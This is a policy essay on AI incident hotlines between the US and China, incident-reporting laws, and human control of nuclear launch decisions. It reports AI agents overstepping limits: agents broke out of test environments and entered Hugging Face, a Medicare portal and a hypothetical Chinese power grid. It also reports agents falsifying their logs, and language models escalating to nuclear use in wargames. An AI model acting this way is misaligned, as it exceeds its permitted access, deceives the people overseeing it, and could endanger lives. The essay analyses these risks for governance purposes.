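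Countries might also draw different lessons from a disaster. In November, an attack that the British government treated as AI-enabled forced services at its work and pensions ministry offline, and investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If something similar but far larger happened between the United States and China, the victim might conclude that the other had attacked it and speed up its own AI programme. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki clearly demonstrated a new danger and led to the Baruch Plan within a year, but they also helped to make the Soviet Union the second nuclear power by the end of 1949.

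So anyone who wants a deeper agreement has a reason to prepare a text before the shock. The fullest government initiative so far is the "Manchester Compact", which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November and hopes to conclude at a G20 summit in November 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks (including incident reporting), independent assessment of AI companies and public benefit. These aims are modest compared with a halt, but the Greek site enikos.gr (2026), citing Politico, reports that Britain will probably still avoid any substantive move at Miami and begin with private talks. Burnham himself told a parliamentary committee that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

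## An incident line between governments and a duty to report

The leaders who used the 1963 hotline commanded the weapons they were writing about. An AI incident usually starts inside a private company, so several people have to notice it, judge it and pass it on before a government can report it over an incident line. A duty to report would leave them fewer of those decisions by requiring them to tell an authority, or another state, about a defined kind of incident within a set time.

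### What the two governments have settled

The Chinese and American announcements of September 2026 described the channel in similar terms, according to The Straits Times, and left open what would count as an incident.

Just before the summit, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed something slightly more specific, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). His talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, also touched on groups outside government that might use AI for biological attacks (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). But in an interview a week after the summit, Bessent described a notification process as something he still planned to propose.

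EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists three questions that still had no public answer by 17 November: who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, and what either side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, each of which would go to a different official.

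*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That probably rules out a neutral body to collect reports, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear accidents. The channel would then run directly between the US and Chinese governments, and nobody else would know whether either was using it honestly.

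### From a laboratory's alarm to a foreign capital

If a company in California is testing an agent and it reaches a foreign computer it was never supposed to touch, somebody at the company has to notice before anything else can happen. In July, Hugging Face announced a break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. An incident line does not help a company notice sooner.

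The company then has to tell its own government. People often propose modeling the AI channel on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 and whose staff exchange arms control notices day and night. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) argues that the model fits AI badly in one respect. Each government already had the information about its own missiles, but companies hold the information about frontier AI, and American regulation gives officials little ability to spot problems independently. Some of this year's break-ins came to light only because the companies reported themselves.

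Companies have reasons to delay reporting an incident, such as a pending lawsuit, a nervous investor or a release date. Bessent told Axios that government reviews of new models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory presses ahead despite safety concerns. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to tell each other.

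Next, officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the other government. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on grave physical or economic damage. His example was an AI system that accidentally launched a cyberattack and forced a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She thinks both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

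Triolo's trigger would catch incidents early, but it might catch far too many. If agents often enter systems they should not, an honest government could send several messages a week, and the other side would stop reading them carefully. Chan's trigger would keep messages rare, but a hospital that has lost its computers already knows about the problem, so the warning would arrive after suspicion had already formed. Hardly anyone would dispute Sisson's nuclear trigger, but the sender may not know that an agent has met it, because armed forces do not publish which civilian networks their command systems depend on.

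A more useful test might be whether the other government would think the intrusion was deliberate if it found the agent first. A quiet entry into a power grid would meet this test even if nothing broke, while a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would not, although it might do more harm. But the test depends on officials judging how an incident looks to the rival government, which Kennedy and Khrushchev did badly in October 1962.

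Warnings about third parties would be easier to send because neither government would have to admit anything. If an American agency discovers a criminal group planning an attack with a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, it can warn Beijing without embarrassment. Bessent clearly has such cases in mind, as he told Axios that Beijing had not realised how powerful its open models were. These warnings could be a sensible way to get both sides used to the channel, but they would give little practice in making the admissions that a near-miss between the two countries would require.

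Somebody must then write and send the message. Triolo suggests technical staff in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies, but it is not obvious who their counterparts would be. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, while in Washington the responsibility is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Bessent, who has done most of the talking about the channel, runs the Treasury. Al-Sayed sees some value in short standard forms like those of the nuclear centres, because agreeing on the fields would force both governments to think about technical and organisational details.

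The last step is for the other government to answer, and it may not do so in time. Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, warn that leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a military AI incident is an attack. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in January that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

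One way to narrow the gap is to give duty officers on both sides standing permission to confirm that a message has arrived, ask factual questions and exchange lists of internet addresses to block. They would not need to assign blame, so they would not need to consult a minister, and leaders could take longer over the political reply. This would work in China only if the leadership delegated that much authority, and Freeman's account gives little reason to expect that soon.

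### An American agent in a Chinese power network

An invented case shows what a message could achieve. An American company is testing an agent on a copy of a power grid's control system. At 01:00 Beijing time the agent finds a way onto the open internet and enters the real network of a provincial power operator in China. At 04:00 the operator's staff notice the intruder, and within an hour they report it, as Chinese rules require. At 09:00, early evening in California, the company notices too, cuts the agent off and rings Washington. Officials argue for four hours about what to do. At 13:00, which is one in the morning in Washington, this message reaches Beijing:

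> At about 01:00 Beijing time, an AI agent run by a private American company entered the network of a power operator in your country. No American official ordered or approved this. The company stopped the agent at 09:00. We attach the addresses it connected from, the accounts it used and the files it left behind. We do not yet know whether it changed any settings. We will write again by 19:00.

Under Jiang's idea for a military AI hotline, one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The message above covers all three. Its admission of ignorance may be the most valuable sentence, because if Washington announced that the agent had done no damage and a substation failed that evening, Beijing would have no reason to believe the next message.

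Chinese officials have already gone eight hours without an explanation for an intrusion from an American address. They would also know that a government that had ordered the intrusion could send much the same message. Washington has accused Chinese state hackers, a group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, of hiding in American power and water networks to prepare for a possible war, and Beijing accuses American agencies of hacking Chinese networks. Officials who know what their own spies do may doubt the story of a runaway agent.

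A bare denial from Washington would give Beijing little reason to believe that an incident was an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an order are equally likely. An innocent American government might deny giving the order 95 times in 100, and a guilty one 90 times. After a denial, Beijing should put the chance of an accident at 95/(95 + 90), or about 51 per cent, up from 50.

Now suppose Washington also hands over passwords and hidden access points that Chinese technicians have not found. An innocent government might do this 60 times in 100. A guilty one would rarely give up access that still worked, say 5 times in 100. The chance of an accident is then 60/(60 + 5), or about 92 per cent. These numbers are made up, but the less willing a guilty government would be to send a message, the more Beijing should believe it.

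So the best evidence is whatever a spy would have reason to withhold. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is persuasive, which is a reason to set a low threshold for reporting. A precise list of what the agent touched also helps, because the operator can compare it with its own records. An outside investigation would help too, although it would take weeks. METR published one on the Hugging Face attack in August. That attack may make the next explanation easier to believe, since Beijing has now seen an American laboratory lose track of agents that attacked another American company.

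The company's own records pose more problems. If the agent had falsified its logs, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the company could unknowingly send Beijing a false account. Complete logs would also reveal how the model works and how well it can break into power grids, which Washington would be very reluctant to share. Chan thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical information that exposes no sensitive details. In this case, that probably means sharing addresses and passwords but not the agent's full logs.

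Governments could also abuse a working channel. If each government gets used to accepting that a rogue agent was to blame, its rival's spies could use that excuse to cover deliberate operations. To discourage this, the two countries could agree that the one whose system was involved always pays for repairs and suspends the system, whoever was at fault. I doubt this would deter an operation that mattered enough, but it would discourage casual use of the excuse.

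The danger is greater if the armed forces also use the same network. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 American nuclear posture review allows for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could read the reaction as an attack and retaliate. Several such exchanges could already have happened by the time the 13:00 message arrived.

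### How earlier lines have worked

The 1963 line first carried serious messages during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on the first morning, and the two exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most useful for the AI case came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. American aircraft took off from a carrier in the Mediterranean, where Soviet ships were watching the fleet, and Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were going only to investigate.

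That message had a good chance of working because it explained something the Soviets could see and were likely to misread, it arrived almost at once, and they could check it by watching the planes. The power grid message might share the first of these advantages but would have neither of the others. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The war ended that day.

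The hotline also carried falsehoods. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over it. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president. In October 2016 the Obama administration warned Moscow against interfering in the American election. It used the link between the two countries' nuclear centres, which they had adapted for cyber incidents three years earlier. Moscow confirmed receipt but did not send its denial until after the vote.

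There is less of a record between the United States and China, and it includes several calls that Chinese officials did not take. On 1 April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. The ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, and other American officials spent hours ringing Chinese officials who did not take their calls, although the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked that day for a call with his counterpart, and China refused.

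Military officers do sometimes get through. Ruhl describes how the defence telephone link, added in 2008, reportedly helped in 2020, when the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack and General Mark Milley assured his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl also warns that hotlines are hard to judge, because governments keep most of the messages secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line. Failures may also be easier to find than successes, since an official who cannot get an answer has a reason to complain in public.

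China stayed silent in 2001 and 2023 mainly because leaders in Beijing either had not decided what to say or wanted to show displeasure, not because of equipment problems. A new AI channel would have the same two problems. A narrow subject and a standard form might reduce the first, because officials can answer a question about internet addresses without taking a position on who owns the airspace. But the more alarming the incident, the more likely political leaders are to take it over from the technicians.

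### The 1986 notification convention

A duty to report goes further than a hotline by obliging a government to speak. The best-known example is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which followed the Chernobyl explosion of 1986. It covers accidents in which radioactive material is released, or is likely to be, and may cross a border in amounts that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A country that has such an accident must notify any states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident and then keep sending what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures. Each member names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

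The convention sets no deadline in hours and has no penalties. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but members may opt out of both. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to. More than 120 states have joined, including Russia, the United States and China.

Governments have reported accidents reasonably well when they could not have hidden them. Japan informed the IAEA within hours of the earthquake that damaged the Fukushima power station in March 2011. But South Korea complained the next month that it had not had proper warning before the plant's owner released slightly radioactive water into the sea.

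In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally, but no country reported an accident. French government scientists traced the cloud to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, and in November the Russian weather service confirmed high readings near Mayak, a large plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company denied any release. In 2019 an international group of scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded that Mayak was the likely source.

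Russia's silence may not have broken the convention. The concentrations over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance for another state. The government that had the accident makes that judgement before anyone else has the facts. An AI agreement that required notice of incidents "significant" to the other country would have the same weakness. It would be better to list specific events, such as any unauthorised entry into a power, hospital or military network.

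The comparison also makes an AI reporting duty look easier than it would be. Ruthenium drifts across borders, where other countries' instruments can detect it, and Moscow's denial convinced few people because scientists could use wind data to trace the release. An AI agent that copies files from a foreign network and leaves may go unnoticed, and a victim who does notice will often struggle to say whose agent it was. An AI duty would therefore have to work even when a government might get away with staying silent, whereas the convention deals with accidents that neighbouring countries will probably discover.

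### Reporting deadlines in four jurisdictions

Several governments already have domestic rules that require companies to report some AI or computer incidents. Triolo thinks a channel between governments would need such rules first.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" by law. The code of practice sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Duty in force since August 2025; the code binds only companies that signed it |
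| California | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| China | Network operators, to cyberspace regulators or the authority for their sector | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | In force since November 2025 |

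The Chinese deadlines are by far the shortest, but they come from a general cybersecurity rule and apply to more serious incidents, such as a leak affecting over a million people or direct losses above five million yuan. The duty falls on the organisation whose network suffers the incident, so a Chinese power operator would have to report an intrusion by an American agent within an hour, but it is unclear whether a Chinese laboratory would have to report anything if its agent entered an American network.

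California's law covers laboratories directly, but its threshold is high. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work) and the other after developers lose control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's legislators brought their act much closer to California's in 2026 but kept its shorter deadline.

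In all four places, the reporting deadline starts to run only when somebody finds out about the incident. None of the rules requires a company or an authority to tell a foreign government, so an incident line would still depend on officials choosing to pass reports on. The United States has no comparable national rule, so a California emergency office could know about an incident that the people running the line in Washington had not heard of.

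### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website for health data. OpenAI was running an internal training and evaluation exercise at the time and reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the access in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

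The 84 days consist of two delays. The company discovered the access 44 to 74 days after it occurred, depending on the date of discovery in August, and the call to Australia came 10 to 40 days later. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay. The table applies each deadline to the case as if the rule had covered it.

| Deadline after discovery | Latest report if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Latest report if it learned on 31 August | Days saved out of 84 |
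|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 August | 31 August | 10 to 40 |
| 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | 7 to 37 |
| 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | 5 to 35 |
| 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | 0 to 25 |

If OpenAI found out at the end of August, it told Australia sooner than a 15-day rule would have required. Even under a four-hour rule, Australia would have gone between 44 and 74 days without knowing, which is more than half of the total delay in every case.

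It is generous to assume that the rules applied. California's law probably did not require a report, because nobody died or lost a billion dollars, and it is doubtful that entering a statistics portal showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's law had not yet taken effect. The European code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest fit, though lawyers could argue about whether this breach was serious enough. China's rule did not cover an American company's agent in an Australian network. OpenAI seems to have told Australia without a clear legal duty under any of the four regimes.

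A deadline that starts at discovery can also reward a company for not looking for incidents. A laboratory that monitors its agents carefully finds more incidents, files more reports and attracts more bad publicity than one that hardly checks. American aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by protecting pilots from some penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes through a confidential system run by NASA. The same offer to AI companies might produce more reports, although Al-Sayed would object that corporate accountability already gets too little attention.

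A duty to search would do more about the first delay. It could give a company a fixed time to review its earlier test runs once it discovers that one of its agents has broken out. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents in the Hugging Face attack. A two-week search starting then would have ended on 3 August and might have uncovered the Medicare access up to four weeks sooner than OpenAI did. It would not have shortened the 32-day delay before 20 July. To avoid that delay, OpenAI would have needed to check its agents' outside connections while the test was running, and Australian officials would have needed to notice the intrusion into their portal.

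## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch decisions

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so several nuclear powers have promised that people will keep control of launch decisions. Rivals can accept such a promise fairly easily, but the promises so far vary widely in what they cover. The process leading to a launch decision starts with satellites, and software could do most of the work before a human gives the order.

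### Four pledges compared

Three allies, the United States, Britain and France, made the first joint pledge in July 2022. They told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warnings and advice a leader receives beforehand, and "executing" covers what happens after the order. Russia and China did not join the pledge.

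In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published nearly the same wording. The statement covers only the decision itself, so a government could comply while letting software judge whether an attack was under way and draft the response.

The widest wording comes from the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution of 1 December. It demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. According to Mennesson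 and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

The United States, Britain and France thus voted against a demand close to their own 2022 promise. They may have objected more to the rest of the resolution than to the demand itself. Its preamble calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and all three countries rely on nuclear deterrence. The American delegation also complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the second American "no" as part of the same outlook.

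The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026 has no agreed public text, and the fullest account is Bessent's television interview of 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". None of his quoted remarks mention nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That account does not mention military decisions.

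The two accounts are compatible, but they overlap very little. Xi's sentence is general enough to apply to a chatbot. Bessent's covers conventional as well as nuclear attacks, so it is broader than the 2024 statement. But being "involved" is a weaker condition than having control, because an officer who presses a confirmation button is involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Nobody has defined "major" either.

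A literal reading of the four texts gives the following coverage for each step between a missile warning and a launch.

| Step | US, Britain and France, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | UN resolution, 2025 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Yes, if critical to the decision | No | Yes, if they count as part of the command system | No |
| Warning assessment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
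| Drawing up options | Yes | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a launch counts as "major" |
| Sending the order | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

### Russia's position

Russia has not joined any pledge of this kind. It came closest in November 2026, when its negotiators discussed a mutual commitment with China and the United States to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that officials turned to the subject after Ukraine and Korea largely dropped off the agenda for a three-way summit in Shenzhen. The declaration that followed contains nothing on AI. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three presidents repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear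 risks, but they set no date for it. Putin told reporters that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The published text does not show whether one of the three objected. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* describes Moscow as the more cautious party, worried about its military freedom of action, but names no source. A better guide is an October Interfax interview with Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department. He accepted the principle of human control over military AI, but said that each state decides for itself what form the control takes and that it need not be direct. He saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions on autonomous weapons.

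Postnikov's definition covered military AI in general, but it would suit an existing Russian nuclear system very well. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders had to switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the military command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

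A president who switches on such a system has exercised human control in Postnikov's sense, hours before anyone knows whether there will be an attack. The officers in the bunker make the final choice, but they rely on evidence from the machine. Replacing them with software would be a small technical change, and a state that defines human control for itself could still claim to have kept its commitment.

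### From the satellite to the silo

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Suppose that detecting and assessing a launch takes 4 minutes, reaching and briefing the president takes 6, and sending the order and getting the American missiles out of their silos takes 8. The president has 12 minutes to decide before a land-based attack arrives. If a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight is aimed at the same silos, the other steps alone take longer than the flight. These are rough, illustrative figures, but the real ones do not seem to allow much more time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide.

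This deadline applies only to a president who wants to use the silo missiles before losing them, because American submarines at sea would survive an attack and could retaliate later. China used to avoid the problem by keeping most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planning to retaliate after an attack. The Pentagon reports that China is now building early-warning satellites and preparing to launch on warning, which would give its leader the same few minutes to decide.

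Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within about a minute, and ground radars detect the missile several minutes later. Software already filters out most of what these sensors record. AI could make fewer mistakes than older programs, particularly with sunlight and clouds, and if it does, governments should use it. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. Engineers have to train and test the system on simulations and ordinary rocket launches, so they cannot know how it would behave in a real attack.

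**Warning assessment.** Duty officers decide how far to believe the sensors, and they also have other intelligence, such as whether bombers have dispersed or submarines have left port. A language model could condense thousands of these reports into one page in seconds. The officers would then be judging the summary, with little time to read the reports themselves. Only the 2022 and 2025 texts clearly apply here, and no pair of rival states has agreed to either.

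Planners prepare possible responses to an attack in advance, and an adviser presents a few of them to the leader. AI could update the plans during a crisis and estimate the casualties from each. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make them. But a leader with six minutes to decide will probably choose from the options presented, so software that ranked a limited strike first and left out waiting for radar confirmation would shape the decision.

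All four pledges apply to the launch decision, the step where AI was least likely to replace anyone. An American president can order a launch without anybody else's consent, and no leader has shown any wish to give that power to a machine. A human does control the decision, but the leader makes it over the telephone, perhaps after being woken, and cannot personally check the warning.

A nuclear launch order goes out as a short coded message, and crews confirm that it is genuine before turning their keys. An American law of December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the checking of these messages or the requirement that people act to carry out the order. It is unclear whether the Biden–Xi sentence covers this step. None of the pledges covers an outsider's AI agent that gets into a military network and blocks or corrupts messages, because governments made promises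 only about their own use of AI.

Using AI in the early steps could give the leader more time to decide. If AI cut the 4-minute assessment to one minute, the president in the example would have 15 minutes instead of 12. This is a serious argument for using AI in those steps, and the best one, but the leader might not get the extra minutes. The rival could respond with faster missiles or by moving submarines closer, and both sides would then depend on the rapid assessment to keep the time they had before.

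### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The most famous case of human judgement in this chain occurred at the assessment step. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new satellite system. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket engines.

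Petrov later gave several reasons for treating the warning as a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew the system was new and did not trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to detect much. He also admitted he had not been sure.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the first reason was. Suppose the satellites produce a false alarm once in ten years and always detect a real attack. In a quiet year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, an alarm is real about one time in a thousand. In a crisis week with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, an alarm is real about 84 per cent of the time, because the chance of a false alarm in any one week is only about 1 in 520.

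Now suppose that 2 per cent of real attacks would consist of only five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that. The probability that the attack is real then falls from 84 per cent to about 17. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is close to Petrov's. He used knowledge about how Americans would fight, which was not in the satellite data.

An engineer could put the same knowledge into a program. But nobody had anticipated this particular failure, and the advantage of having Petrov there was that he could draw on whatever seemed relevant, including his low opinion of the equipment. An AI model trained on broad military writing might be able to do this too, but it might also have learned from that writing that limited strikes are plausible.

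The Petrov case is weaker evidence for human control than people often claim. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he said. Another officer might have passed the alarm on as real. Tension was very high after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, so that officer could easily have thought war more likely than Petrov did. Requiring a human to assess warnings does not guarantee that the person will be as sceptical as Petrov.

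### How readily people defer to machines

Experiments suggest that people are not usually sceptical of automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that prompted them to act. The researchers told them beforehand that the gauges were always right but the computer could be wrong. When the computer missed a problem, its users noticed the problem about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the computer. When the computer gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, roughly two thirds of its users followed it.

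A more recent study comes closer to a decision to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them whether to fire at one of the targets from a drone. An AI system gave its opinion, and participants could change their answers. The AI's opinions were random, but participants reversed their choice in 58 per cent of disagreements in one experiment and 67 per cent in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

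These people were volunteers in a laboratory, and trained officers might do better. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Training may help if it teaches people how the system fails.

Military training can also make operators more likely to accept a machine's mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing its two crew, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators formally controlled the decision to fire, but a British inquiry found that the US Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the software.

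Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council made a similar point to VOA about the Trump–Xi understanding, saying that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A person who has a few minutes and no evidence independent of the machine's recommendation will find it hard to disagree. Requiring a second source of evidence that does not pass through the same software, such as a radar with its own operators, would do more for human control than requiring a person's signature.

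### Language models in simulated crises

To learn what AI might advise leaders who rely on it, researchers have begun letting language models play governments in invented crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), which started much of this work, simulated eight countries over 14 days. In each run, one model controlled all eight and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even in a scenario with no initial conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as an assistant.

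Newer models have not clearly become more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced an intention and then picked a move, which could differ from the announcement. The possible moves ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning a smaller one intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model chose to give in to its opponent, even when it was losing.

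The most relevant result is that GPT-5.2, which was restrained and often lost in games without a fixed end, escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A leader with ten minutes to decide might get much more aggressive advice from such a model than the games without deadlines would suggest.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice of seven models on 400 written scenarios and collected more than 66,000 answers. Some models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, recommended less escalation than others. Models also tended to recommend less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain in similar situations. An officer who saw only one recommendation could not notice these differences.

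But the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) repeated the design of Rivera and colleagues with two simple, non-technical changes, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to keep such models out of national security work were premature. Their result also means that a poorly chosen instruction could make a model escalate more.

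Payne's 95 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. The study had only 21 games, the designer wrote the scenarios and the escalation ladder, and chance could make a move more escalatory than the one the model had picked. No humans played the same games for comparison. A model may also treat a described crisis as fiction, where a nuclear exchange is a normal part of the plot. Armed forces would probably use specially adapted systems, and the companies have since released newer models.

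Most of these simulations put the model in the leader's role, which every pledge rules out. A more useful experiment would keep a human leader and a short deadline, vary whether the adviser is an officer, a model or both, and measure how often the leader launches on a false warning. Until somebody runs this experiment with experienced officials, researchers can only infer how AI advice would affect launch decisions from separate evidence on deference and escalation.

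### Checking a promise about software

States cannot verify the pledges by inspecting each other's command systems, because no nuclear power would let a rival see how its system works. Even if one did, inspections would settle little. Inspectors can return and recount missiles, but engineers could change a command system's software within an hour of a visit. Inspectors who found a person at every step would also have to judge whether that person ever disagreed with the machine.

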